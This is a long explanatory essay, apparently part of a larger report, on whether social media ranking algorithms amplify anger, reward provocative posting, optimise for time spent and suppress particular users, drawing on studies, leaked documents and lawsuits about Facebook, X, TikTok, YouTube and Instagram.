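A feed can be hostile because of the accounts someone follows. Someone who follows 50 furious commentators will see angry posts however the feed is ordered. Many early studies found that angry posts got more likes and shares, but they did not account for who followed the people posting them. Similarly, later studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, although many people had believed that YouTube was leading them there.

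Comparison with a chronological feed largely answers this objection, because that feed draws on the same followed accounts. Twitter's ranked feed was angrier than its chronological feed for the same people, and Facebook's was more uncivil than the feeds of people randomly assigned to chronological order, so the accounts people follow cannot explain the whole difference. However, Twitter's For You feed also includes strangers' posts, so some of the extra anger there may have come from accounts that participants never chose. Twitter's system still selected those posts, but showing fewer posts from strangers might remove more of them than changing the ranking weights would.

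Users might also prefer the angrier posts from the accounts they follow but have no way to ask for them, in which case the ranking gives them what they would have picked. Participants' stated preferences are evidence against this for political tweets, since they wanted the ranked ones less. There is more support for it in the case of hostility towards opponents, which people kept when their own answers set the order. People in the Facebook experiment who saw fewer posts from their own side also engaged with a larger share of those that remained, so some demand for partisan content clearly comes from users.

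That demand does not determine how a feed should be ranked, because which behaviour counts depends on the formula. In the X study, people liked and reposted posts that fitted their values and sometimes replied to posts that didn't. The same behaviour will therefore give a different picture of people if the formula mostly weights likes and reposts than if it mostly weights replies.

The supply of posts is harder to separate from the ranking. People discover accounts to follow in their ranked feeds, and posters may learn to write what those feeds reward. Both effects would put more angry posts in the chronological feed too, so comparing the two feeds could understate ranking's effect. The experiments on Facebook had the same limitation, because volunteers with a chronological feed were still reading posts by people who wrote for an audience with ranked feeds.

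## Does ranking teach publishers, politicians and users to post angrier content?

People who post for an audience can usually see which of their posts do well. If the angry ones get the most comments and views, they may conclude that the algorithm favours anger and write more of it. Their followers, including those who have switched to a chronological feed, will then see angrier posts.

A ranking formula can greatly change what people post while barely changing the order of any one feed. An A/B test would probably miss this effect, because a newspaper writes the same posts for readers in both groups. If the test covers 1% of users, the newspaper won't notice the new ranking. If it covers enough users to change what the editors publish, both groups will see the angrier headlines.

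### BuzzFeed and the European parties

In autumn 2018, several months after Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around meaningful social interactions (MSI), BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain, according to Hagey and Horwitz. His main example was a BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were criticising BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching people. Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", and that junk science, disturbing news and gross images were also doing well.

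At 15 points each, 16,000 ordinary comments would have earned 240,000 points whether they praised BuzzFeed or attacked it, before any reduction for comments from strangers.

BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain, since its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost 46% over the same period, compared with 12% for ABC News, so being divisive did not protect a publisher's overall traffic. But Facebook had deliberately moved reach from publishers to friends and family, so a publisher could lose traffic overall while its most divisive posts did better than its other posts. Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and cited it in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

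Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two of its researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted its posts from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm".

Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook. Many, including some that had turned negative themselves, worried about the long-term effects on democracy.

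The Polish figures are the most direct evidence in these documents that a formula changed what people posted, but they are one team's estimate of its own behaviour. It is also easier for a party to blame Facebook than to take responsibility for its attacks. Parties tend to attack each other more around elections, and Poland had held local elections the previous autumn and was about to vote in European ones. But parties in several countries made the same complaint, and did so privately to Facebook, which could act on it.

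Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. This is weaker evidence because the period began before Facebook changed its formula, and the clashes themselves could explain the rise.

### Posts about the other side

The Spanish parties' impression fits a study of American posts. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2,730,215 tweets and Facebook posts by news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from the years before the 2020 election. They counted the words in each post that referred to either political side, such as politicians' names or "leftist", and the words that expressed emotion. They estimated how the number of shares varied with each extra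 word of either kind, allowing for the account's follower count and whether the post included a link or a picture.

| Each additional word | Difference in shares |
|---|---|
| About the other side | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral emotion | +10% |
| About the author's own side | No clear difference |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

The 67% is an average of about 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. A Democratic senator could therefore expect a post that named one Republican to get about twice as many shares as a similar post that named none.

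A post can name an opponent without being hostile. One of the most-shared Facebook posts from the liberal outlets only announced that Donald Trump had been impeached. But each additional word about the other side was associated with more than twice as many angry reactions, so many of these posts did make readers angry.

Rathje and colleagues could not separate readers' taste from the effect of the ranking that decided which posts they saw. A politician choosing what to write can ignore this distinction, because attacks get more shares either way. It matters more to anyone who blames the ranking, since politicians might also have learned from readers' shares in a chronological feed that attacks spread.

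People also share negative news articles to social media more than other articles, according to *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*. But the advantage of attacking opponents varies. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* looked at posts by partisan accounts around two events in July 2024, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Hostility to the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement for both parties. Immediately after each party's leader came under threat, solidarity with its own side became a much better predictor than before, so a politician who followed engagement would, for a short time, have learned to rally supporters.

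### Learning from likes

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested whether ordinary users learn from feedback too. They counted a tweet as outraged if its author responded to a perceived moral wrong with feelings such as anger or disgust, and blamed someone or wanted them punished. They trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane.

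When likes and shares for a person's outraged tweets doubled, that person expressed 2–3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting, or about one extra outraged tweet for every 40. The estimate allows for how much people tweeted and how much feedback their other tweets got, so it does not simply show that popular people tweet more. The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting for longer and for people in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common.

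An increase of 2–3% is small, and it would keep compounding only if the feedback also kept growing. Brady and colleagues argue that it could still add up across a whole network, or matter for political leaders, whose feedback can increase by well over 100%.

Two experiments with 120 people each tested cause and effect. Participants scrolled through a simulated feed in which either most tweets or none expressed outrage. Over 30 rounds, they then chose between an outraged tweet and a neutral one to post, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets got more likes on average. Among people who had seen the neutral feed, the odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% per round. At that rate, someone who starts by choosing outrage half the time will choose it about 72% of the time ten rounds later. Among people who had seen the outraged feed,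 the odds rose by only about 4% per round, but these people were much more likely to choose outrage from the start.

In the second experiment, people who had seen the neutral feed got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose them, so likes can teach people to avoid outrage as well as to express it.

The experiments show that people quickly notice what an audience rewards. They are weaker evidence about what people will say under their own names, since participants chose from ready-made tweets and risked nothing by posting them. The experiments also had no ranking algorithm. In a real feed, ranking affects what users learn because it determines how many people see a post and can like it.

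Users seem to learn less from disapproval. In the Twitter data, getting less feedback than usual for outrage predicted less outrage the next day among the political users, but not among the others. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) studied people on X whose posts had received a community note, a correction written by other users. It compared 2,260 accounts by whether the replies correcting them became more outraged after the note appeared, and found no detectable difference in how much they posted afterwards. The comparison was exploratory, but it gives no sign that angry replies discourage people from posting, and those who judge their posts by the number of replies may even see angry ones as a success.

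People also learn from what others post, and they can misread it. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, by Brady, Luo and colleagues, Twitter users reported how outraged they felt when they wrote a tweet, and other people who judged the tweets consistently overestimated that outrage. A newcomer who copies the tone of a feed may therefore be copying more anger than the posters felt.

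### Acting on a theory of the algorithm

Some posters act on beliefs about how the ranking works, as well as copying what succeeds. *The Pin of Shame* (2025) describes creators who pin abusive comments to the top of their own comment sections, partly because they believe the algorithm rewards controversy. They know that doing so may upset them, and weigh the distress against the extra reach they hope to get. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that some creators made more provocative content because they thought recommendation algorithms favoured it, and that others thought toxic comments might help a post.

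These beliefs can change what people post even if they are wrong or out of date. In early 2026, creators were still getting advice about replies on X that relied on the 2023 weights. Anyone who started arguments because of that advice added to the arguments on X, even if the current formula didn't reward them. If a company stops rewarding anger, people may keep posting angry content until they notice the change, and some may not believe it.

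### A model of competing creators

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, use a mathematical model to work out what happens when creators compete for the top place in a feed. Each creator makes one post and decides how much quality and how much provocation to put into it. In their simplest example:

score = quality + provocation

cost to the creator = quality + γ × provocation

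benefit to the reader = quality − provocation ÷ tolerance + baseline

The number γ (gamma) is less than one because making a post provocative takes less effort than making it good. A few words can make a post more sensational, but checking its facts takes time. The baseline is the benefit readers get from a post that took no effort. Readers are willing to read a post only if its benefit to them is at least zero, and the platform shows each reader the highest-scoring post that meets this condition.

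Suppose that γ is 0.1 and that the tolerance and the baseline are both 1. Four possible posts compare as follows.

| Post | Quality | Provocation | Score | Cost | Reader's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick remark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Careful article | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cheap insult | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Well-made provocation | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.65 | 0 |

The insult scores as much as the careful article for a tenth of the effort. The well-made provocation scores higher than either and still takes less effort than the article. It needs some quality because readers would otherwise refuse to read something so provocative, so the model predicts that better posts will often be more provocative.

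In this version of the model, competition pushes creators to add provocation until readers are barely willing to read their posts. If the platform chose posts at random, creators would have no reason to make an effort, and readers would get quick remarks with a benefit of 1. Readers are therefore better off with random selection than with engagement ranking. This result depends on all readers having the same tolerance for provocation and getting some benefit from effortless posts. In another version, with two types of reader, engagement ranking can serve readers better than random selection.

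In the model, publishing a formula could also improve what people read, because creators who put less effort into working out how to provoke have more left for quality. With γ at 0.5, a creator who has 1 unit of effort and adds as much provocation as readers will accept can reach a quality of only 0.33. With γ at 0.1, the same creator can reach 0.82. But this assumes that creators understand the published formula, and many misread X's weights.

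Immorlica and colleagues tested the link between quality and provocation using survey data that Milli and colleagues had collected on Twitter. They measured quality by likes, which is questionable because people may like a tweet for its anger. Angrier tweets tended to get more likes, but the correlation was weak (0.13 in the ranked feed).

*Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) models people who post to be popular, some of whom pretend to have strong opinions. In this model, showing posts to like-minded readers, which many people worry increases polarization, can reduce the pretending if each post has little visibility. Engineers can't use models like these to measure how much anger a real formula produces, but they can use them to anticipate effects that an A/B test would miss. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron,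 Krauth and colleagues, 2022) proposes using such models to check a ranking algorithm before a company launches it.

### X's labels for bait

If posters learn from rewards, a platform can influence what they post by changing what it rewards. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in a post quoted by Gault that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, meaning posts designed to make them angry. X knew that angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. Bier said X had responded by giving the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts. In the August code, the weight on a reply rises from 5 to 20 when two people follow each other, so Bier may have meant that X added 15 to the weight, not that it multiplied the weight by 15. Either way, someone who provokes strangers into replying now gains less than someone who gets friends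 to reply.

On 19 November 2026, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. Its AI system, Grok, assigns them to posts from accounts of any size. According to X's description in the code, if a post has the reply label, predicted replies don't count towards its ranking. The share and click labels work the same way, and shares include copied links.

The labels were inactive at first. Since an update in early December, the published code has looked them up for the top 200 candidate posts for a feed. The last switch, which would subtract points from labelled posts, is not in the public code, so outsiders cannot confirm that the penalty is active. It probably is, or soon will be, because X would have little reason to look up the labels for every feed without using them.

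The penalty would be severe. In the earlier example with X's August weights, the post calling people who cycle to work selfish got 0.075 points from predicted replies. Without those points, it would have scored −0.046, far below the photo of the railway station.

But that post does not ask anyone to reply. The labels clearly cover requests such as "like if you agree", but it is less clear whether Grok would apply them to an insult that makes people want to answer. If it doesn't, a poster who switches from asking for replies to insulting cyclists will keep the points. A separate rule may limit some of these posts, because X keeps posts it has labelled as insulting people out of the For You feeds of users who don't follow the author.

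### Paying creators

BuzzFeed and the Polish party responded to reach without Facebook paying them for each view. X has paid creators directly since July 2023, which gives them another reason to want reach and can attract people who have no cause or business to promote.

Robby Lefkowitz, who posts on X as Murray Hill Guy, has earned a little under $80,000 from the platform. In *One of X’s most notorious ragebaiters explains how the outrage business earned him $80,000*, Roytburg (2026) reports that he often posts recordings of women's dating profiles and asks his followers to comment on the women's looks. Lefkowitz told Roytburg that "any engagement is good". He says he stands by about 80% of his posts and means the rest to be more provocative. One post about a cancelled date got more than 50 million views, and his next fortnightly payment was "in the thousands".

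Lefkowitz started the account because he was bored, and he also earns money from advertising deals and coaching. He and other paid creators say the payments did not create their urge to post but helped change what appeared on X. Their statements cannot show how much of the provocation came from the money, because the same posts also brought them followers. Other creators have earned money from X with less controversial posts.

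X called the payment scheme "misaligned" and closed it on 7 September 2026, having already tried to fix parts of it. In July, Bier announced that anyone who solicited engagement three or more times would lose their payments, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X updates its engagement bait detection*. X had also found 1.5 million stolen posts in one payment period and begun sending the money for copied posts to their original authors. According to Social Media Today, Musk had dropped an earlier change to the payments after some of his favourite users complained.

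The replacement, Original Content Rewards, pays for views by Premium subscribers in the home feed. To join, an account needs 500 verified followers and 500,000 such views in the previous 90 days. The rules exclude copied posts, requests for engagement and "potentially harmful" content. X can also use payments to encourage a particular kind of post without changing the ranking. In November, it offered some users cash bonuses for videos, according to Hutchinson's *X launches new bonus program for video creators* (2026).

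The new scheme gives people less reason to copy posts or beg for replies, but it may do less to discourage angry posts. X defines original content as posts that reflect "your own voice, perspective, expertise, or creativity", according to Tubefilter's *X replaces revenue sharing model with new program centered around original content* (2026). An insult can easily meet that definition. Because pay depends on views in the home feed, creators will still earn more from whatever the ranking promotes, unless X decides a post is harmful. X approved Lefkowitz for the new scheme on its first day.

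## Does the algorithm want to keep people on the app?

Platforms earn money from adverts and can show more of them to people who scroll for longer, so many users conclude that companies build their feeds to maximize time on the app. Some ranking formulas include a term for time spent. In others, time counts for little or nothing, but engineers may still keep changes that make people stay longer.

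### Four places to look for time

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, point out that "platforms maximize X" can mean four things. Their paper came from a one-day workshop where 18 people from platforms, universities and a research institute compared what they knew about ranking. The last column below applies the four meanings to time.

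| Level | How the company uses it | Example for time |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | As a target for a team or the whole business | Total hours per day |
| Team goal over 6–12 months | To compare users who got a team's changes with users who did not | Extra minutes per user |
| Launch decision | To judge one change after a week or two | Minutes gained or lost in the test |
| Ranking formula | To score each post for each viewer | Predicted seconds on the post |

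The paper's examples of company goals are daily users, revenue and quality. Time spent on the app often rises with daily users, but a company that has to choose may accept less time to get more people to come back.

Ranking keeps people on the app longer than a chronological feed does. When Facebook gave some users a nearly chronological feed in a 2018 experiment, their time on the site had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. In the 2020 election study, the chronological feed cut the time people spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts per day than other users.

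These experiments don't show which part of the ranking kept people there. A formula based only on likes could have a similar effect, because people may stay longer when they find more that they like.

### TikTok's equation

In December 2021, Ben Smith of the New York Times reported on a leaked document called "TikTok Algo 101", which engineers in Beijing wrote to explain the algorithm to non-technical staff. TikTok confirmed it was genuine. According to Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times*, the news site Protocol then found the same formula, word for word, in a Chinese guide that had been online since January. That guide seemed to describe Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart.

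In simplified form, the formula is:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Smith did not define the letters. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, interprets P as a predicted probability, E as an estimated amount of time, and V as the value TikTok places on each action. If so, the formula is the same kind of weighted sum that Facebook and X use, with predicted viewing time as one of the terms.

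The leak didn't include the values, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether TikTok gives more weight to time than to likes. Earlier in 2021, the Wall Street Journal had tried to find out by setting up more than 100 automated accounts with invented interests. TikTok identified most of these interests in under two hours. The reporters concluded that the heaviest weights were on how long an account watched a video, whether it watched again and whether it paused. Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm* reported TikTok's objection that the accounts did not behave like real people, who have diverse interests. The objection is fair if the test is used to describe a typical feed, but it matters less for the narrower finding that the system responds to viewing time.

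Time was part of TikTok's formula and also one of its goals. A chart of company metrics in the document put daily active users at the top, with time spent and "retention" (how often people come back) beneath. The chart showed both as depending on likes, comments and video quality.

Even so, the document suggests lowering the scores of videos in a category the viewer has already watched that day, to avoid boredom, rather than always picking the video that would hold them longest. Someone who has just seen six cooking videos might well watch a seventh, but a feed of only cooking videos could put them off opening the app the next day.

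TikTok's ranking also seems to reward videos that people finish, not just those they watch for longer. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan notes that videos under 15 seconds still dominated TikTok after it allowed longer ones, perhaps because people are more likely to watch them to the end. Someone who finishes a 12-second clip has watched for less time than someone who gives up halfway through a one-minute clip, so a formula that counted only seconds would favour the longer clip.

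### YouTube's switch to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Uploaders responded with misleading thumbnails, often sexual ones, so the company began to count how long people watched after clicking.

Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) describe how YouTube predicted this in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. Their model learned from past recommendations, some of which people had clicked on and some of which they had ignored. In training, each ignored recommendation counted once, while each clicked one counted in proportion to the time the person then spent watching. The model learned to estimate the following ratio:

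odds = total seconds watched ÷ number of times people ignored the video

People usually ignore most recommendations, so this is usually close to the average number of seconds watched each time YouTube recommends the video. Here are two invented videos, each recommended 1,000 times.

| | Misleading thumbnail | Accurate thumbnail |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 20 |
| Average time watched after a click | 20 seconds | 300 seconds |
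| Total time watched | 2,000 seconds | 6,000 seconds |
| Time per recommendation | 2 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Odds the model would learn | 2,000 ÷ 900 = 2.2 | 6,000 ÷ 980 = 6.1 |

The misleading video gets five times as many clicks as the other video but only about a third as much watch time, because most people who click on it soon leave. It would rank higher if YouTube ranked by clicks, but it ranks lower by watch time.

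Ranking by expected watch time favors long videos. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of watching a 90-second clip to the end and a 10% chance of watching ten minutes of a lecture. The expected times are 54 seconds and 60 seconds, so the lecture ranks first even though the person is six times as likely to choose the clip. The formula also counts a lecture that fascinated someone the same as one they left running while they cooked.

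Viewing time was YouTube's company goal as well as part of its ranking formula. In 2012, its managers set a target of a billion hours of viewing per day by the end of 2016, as the investor John Doerr recounts in *Measure What Matters*. The belief that the algorithm wants to keep people watching was therefore correct about YouTube in those years.

YouTube has since added other terms. It asks a small sample of viewers what they thought of a video, then uses a model trained on their answers to predict how other viewers would have answered. A 2019 paper by YouTube's engineers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, describes ranking videos by these predictions alongside predicted engagement. YouTube has also trained models to recognise "sensationalistic tabloid content", which people may watch for a long time without thinking well of it.

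Surveys are harder to use than watch time. Few people give low ratings on an ordinary five-point scale, which may be why one YouTube survey offered four favourable options, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", and only one unfavourable one. The answers are also hard to predict. One unnamed platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. YouTube does not publish its weights, so outsiders can't tell how often a video with a predicted rating of "absolutely outstanding" ranks above one that people are predicted to watch for five minutes longer.

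### What a minute is worth on X

X's formula includes viewing time, but the weight looks tiny. In August 2026, each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004, so a minute added 0.24 points. A like predicted with certainty would have added 0.5, as much as 125 seconds of viewing. A separate prediction of whether the person would pause on the post had a weight of zero, according to JOPR.

But everyone who sees a post spends some time on it and may not give it a like. If the model predicts a 2% chance of a like, the like term adds 0.01 points, the same as two and a half seconds of viewing. Ten seconds of viewing would add four times as much. This again assumes the time predictions are in plain seconds.

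Twitter's 2023 formula appeared to have no term for how long people stayed, but the documentation published with the weights suggests that Twitter still cared about it. As ernests quotes it in the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, Twitter originally set the weights so that, on average, each predicted action would contribute about equally to the score, and had since adjusted them periodically "to optimize for platform metrics".

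If likes and replies contributed equally overall with weights of 0.5 and 13.5, then likes were 27 times as common as replies. The high weight on replies may have begun as a correction for their rarity, without anyone deciding that a reply was worth 27 times as much as a like.

The later adjustments are better evidence for the folk account, because they show that Twitter tuned the formula to improve metrics outside it. The quoted passage does not name those metrics. ernests suggests time on the platform, depth of conversation and retention, which are plausible but ernests' own interpretation. If time was among them, engineers could have raised the weight on replies because arguments kept people on the site, even though the formula itself contained only likes, replies and other actions.

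Outsiders usually can't check whether a ranking algorithm was tuned to keep people on the app. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code that X published in 2025 backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where it depended on something X had left out. The omissions included the values of 30 ranking weights, all set to zero in the public code. They note that companies routinely withhold their tuning procedures even when they share a system's code. X has since published its weights, but the weights don't show which test results led engineers to choose them.

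Musk said in 2023 that X's algorithm tried to optimize time spent on the app. In January 2026, when Social Media Today considered whether X's new algorithm was driving more engagement, it cited comments about time spent from Nikita Bier, then X's head of product. This suggests that X used time as one measure of how well the new system worked, whatever weight it had in the formula.

### When companies accept less time

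Facebook has kept changes that reduced the time people spent on it, so time was not all the company wanted. Early in 2018, Zuckerberg told investors that recent changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut time on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours per day. With about 1.4 billion daily users, that was around two minutes each.

Zuckerberg presented this as good for users and, in the long run, good for the business. The staff's fears about the decline in posts and comments support the claim about the business. Losing two minutes of video per day may have seemed acceptable if it got friends to talk to each other again.

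Facebook had accepted shorter visits, but it was less willing to lose users altogether. After the new formula began to reduce its daily users in India, the company brought back more video in some countries.

In July 2026, X accepted a much smaller drop in time spent when it boosted posts from "mutuals", people who follow each other. The boost applies only to original posts and raises the weight on a predicted reply, so a mutual's post gains little if the viewer is unlikely to reply to it. X's test reportedly raised the number of original posts by 1.8% and cut time spent by 0.13%. For someone who uses X for half an hour a day, that is a little over two seconds a day.

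Bier explained the change in terms of the mood of the site. *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports him as saying that the algorithm had been missing information about mutual follows, so people saw fewer replies from friends and the reply section felt "more like a battleground". He also hoped the change would help groups form around shared interests. In the August post that Gault quoted, Bier said the boost had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He did not say how X had measured this, and a tenfold drop would be surprising from a change that barely affected how long people stayed.

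As with comments on Facebook, replies from friends may lead people to post more, which gives everyone else more to read. A loss of 0.13% in a short test could become a gain after a year, although X has not published a result showing this.

Two longer experiments show that accepting a short-term loss in engagement can increase it later. In one, YouTube lowered the scores of videos that its software classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less. After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change. Launch tests usually last two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so an engineer who had to decide then would have seen only the loss.

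Facebook ran a similar test in reverse, removing many of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. Dropping the penalties on clickbait and ad-heavy websites had the largest effects. After a month these users were more active than everyone else, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

Both results suggest that people tire of a feed that is good at keeping them on the app for one evening. They also make it hard to credit a company with restraint when it accepts a small drop in time spent, because it could be acting out of concern for users or to retain them. YouTube's switch in 2012 followed the same pattern, as clicks fell at first and retention improved later.

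Better evidence of restraint would be a company accepting a lasting fall in the number of people who come back. When Facebook's model for demoting posts that were "bad for the world" made people open the app less often, the company chose a weaker version. Cunningham and colleagues list other reasons for companies to give up engagement, namely ethics and pressure from advertisers, regulators, app stores and the media. But a bet on long-term use explains most of the public examples at least as well as restraint does.

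According to Narayanan, engineers rely on engagement because they have no good way to connect one decision about one post with whether someone will still be using the app next year. They use the viewer's immediate reactions as a stand-in. The workshop participants thought some reactions were better stand-ins than others. They considered time spent on a post more useful than whether the person saw it, and a long comment more useful than a short one. A company can therefore include time spent in its formula to help predict return visits, even if it does not care about time for its own sake.

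### Evidence from courts and regulators

Lawsuits over harm to young people have made some company goals public. In February 2026, Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in a case brought by a young woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had damaged her mental health. Her lawyer showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set goals of raising time spent by double-digit percentages. A company document from 2022 listed "milestones" for Instagram under which the average user's time would rise from 40 minutes per day in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026.

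Zuckerberg replied that Meta used to have goals for time but had since changed its approach, and that managers used the milestones to check how the company was doing. The emails show that time was a target at the highest level in 2014 and 2015. The later document is more ambiguous, because a company can forecast 46 minutes without telling its ranking team to aim for that figure, and the figures alone don't show whether engineers rejected changes that would have reduced time.

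In October 2024, faulty redactions exposed court papers from Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok. The papers describe an internal test of a tool that was supposed to limit teenagers' use by showing them a prompt after an hour on the app. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes per day to 107. A project manager had written that the goal was not to reduce time spent. TikTok responded that the state had chosen misleading quotations and taken old documents out of context.

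Whether such a tool is on by default can greatly affect how many people use it. An internal Meta document from 2021, cited in a case brought by Massachusetts, compared two ways of letting people hide like counts. When people had to turn the setting on themselves, 0.72% did so. When Meta turned it on for them, 35% left it on. Young users also told Meta that changing their notification settings was overwhelming. A company that offers a time limit but leaves it off by default can therefore expect people to spend almost as much time on the app as before.

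In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the EU's Digital Services Act. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer, not a ruling. The Commission objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and said people could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them.

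Only one of those four features involves ranking. Social media companies employ psychologists, but according to Narayanan, their expertise is useful for designing an app's screens and buttons, and little of it goes into the recommendation models, which rely mostly on patterns in users' past behavior. Users who feel trapped by an app may be right, but the algorithm may be only partly responsible, since a chronological feed can also scroll without end, play videos automatically and send a notification at bedtime.

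## Does the algorithm deliberately suppress or favour particular people and views?

When a post reaches far fewer people than usual, its author may suspect a shadow ban, in which the platform secretly limits who can see it. Other users believe that feeds favour the platform's owner or one side in politics. Both beliefs imply that someone at the company chose this outcome. Some people at these companies did make such choices, but a ranking formula can have the same effect without being designed to target anyone.

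### How a post can reach followers and nobody else

The term "shadow ban" comes from internet forums of the early 2000s, where moderators could hide a user's posts from everyone except that user. According to Inforrm (2022), platforms that deny shadow banning usually rely on this old meaning. Most users now use the term for any cut in reach that the platform doesn't tell them about. Most platforms admit to reducing the visibility of some posts, and YouTube and Facebook call this their policy on "borderline content". In *Do Not Recommend*, Gillespie (2022) is reluctant to use that term and finds the critics' words, "shadowbanning" and "suppression", more compelling.

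X's August code shows that X labels posts and accounts for things like spam, malicious links, insults and impersonation. Depending on the labels, a visibility filter shows the post, covers it with a warning or drops it. According to JOPR, the filter makes 26 fewer checks if the viewer follows the author, so a post can vanish from strangers' feeds and still reach followers. Antipov points out that this would explain why some authors keep getting reactions from their regular audience while new views suddenly stop.

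One of these labels is for "high recall" spam, meaning X has tuned the detector to catch as much spam as possible and accepts more false alarms. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are spam, and the detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the legitimate posts. It would label 9,500 spam posts and 9,900 legitimate ones, so more than half of the posts it hid from strangers would be legitimate. These numbers are invented, but any detector that looks for something rare has this problem.

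An author usually can't tell whether a label or a low score limited a post's reach. Suppose Mina sells pottery, and her posts typically reach 400 followers and 1,600 strangers. Today's post reaches 400 followers and hardly anyone else. The cause could be a spam label, a model's prediction that strangers would ignore the post, or unusually strong competition from other posts that day. Her followers' reactions don't show which it was, because people who already know her work are more likely to respond than strangers.

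Outsiders with more accounts can test for suppression better than Mina can. For The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024), reporters interviewed 20 Instagram users who believed the platform had blocked or demoted their posts, then tested its moderation on 82 new accounts and 14 existing ones. They found that Instagram heavily demoted non-graphic images of war and hid comments without telling anyone. This is good evidence that the users had noticed something real, but it doesn't show that anyone at Instagram wanted to silence them. A detector for graphic violence could also flag a photo of a ruined street by mistake.

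### What users noticed and platforms denied

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2020 that "Shadowbanning is not a thing", as quoted in *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*. Kelley Cotter of Penn State interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and read their posts, blogs and videos about shadowbanning for a study titled *Shadowbanning is not a thing*.

Cotter uses the term "black box gaslighting" for the way the company led some influencers to doubt what they had observed. When influencers noticed that their posts had stopped reaching people, the company told them they were mistaken, or blamed a glitch, dull posts or chance. Its answer carries more weight than theirs because only the company can see inside the system.

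Glitches and dull posts do reduce reach, so the company's explanation may have been right in many cases. Seventeen interviews can't show how many of these influencers Instagram had demoted. But the influencers were right that the practice existed, even if some were wrong about their own posts. Instagram did keep some posts out of its recommendations, and it later built a tool, Account Status, to notify people when this happens to them.

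Twitter's denial was more careful. In 2018 it defined shadow banning as making someone's posts undiscoverable to everyone but the author. It said it did not do this, and certainly not for political reasons. In December 2022, after Musk bought the company, the journalist Bari Weiss published screenshots of an internal tool as part of a series called the Twitter Files. They showed that Twitter had put the conservative activist Charlie Kirk's account under a "Do Not Amplify" setting and kept Jay Bhattacharya, a critic of Covid lockdowns, off its trending list. Messing found a reference to "Do Not Amplify" in the code that Twitter released a few months later.

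Twitter's statement was true by its own definition, since people could still find these accounts, but it would have misled most readers. The screenshots are strong evidence that Twitter limited particular people without telling them, but weaker evidence of political bias, because Weiss showed only a handful of accounts. Testing for bias would require comparing those accounts with left-wing accounts that had posted similar things.

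### Under the Hood

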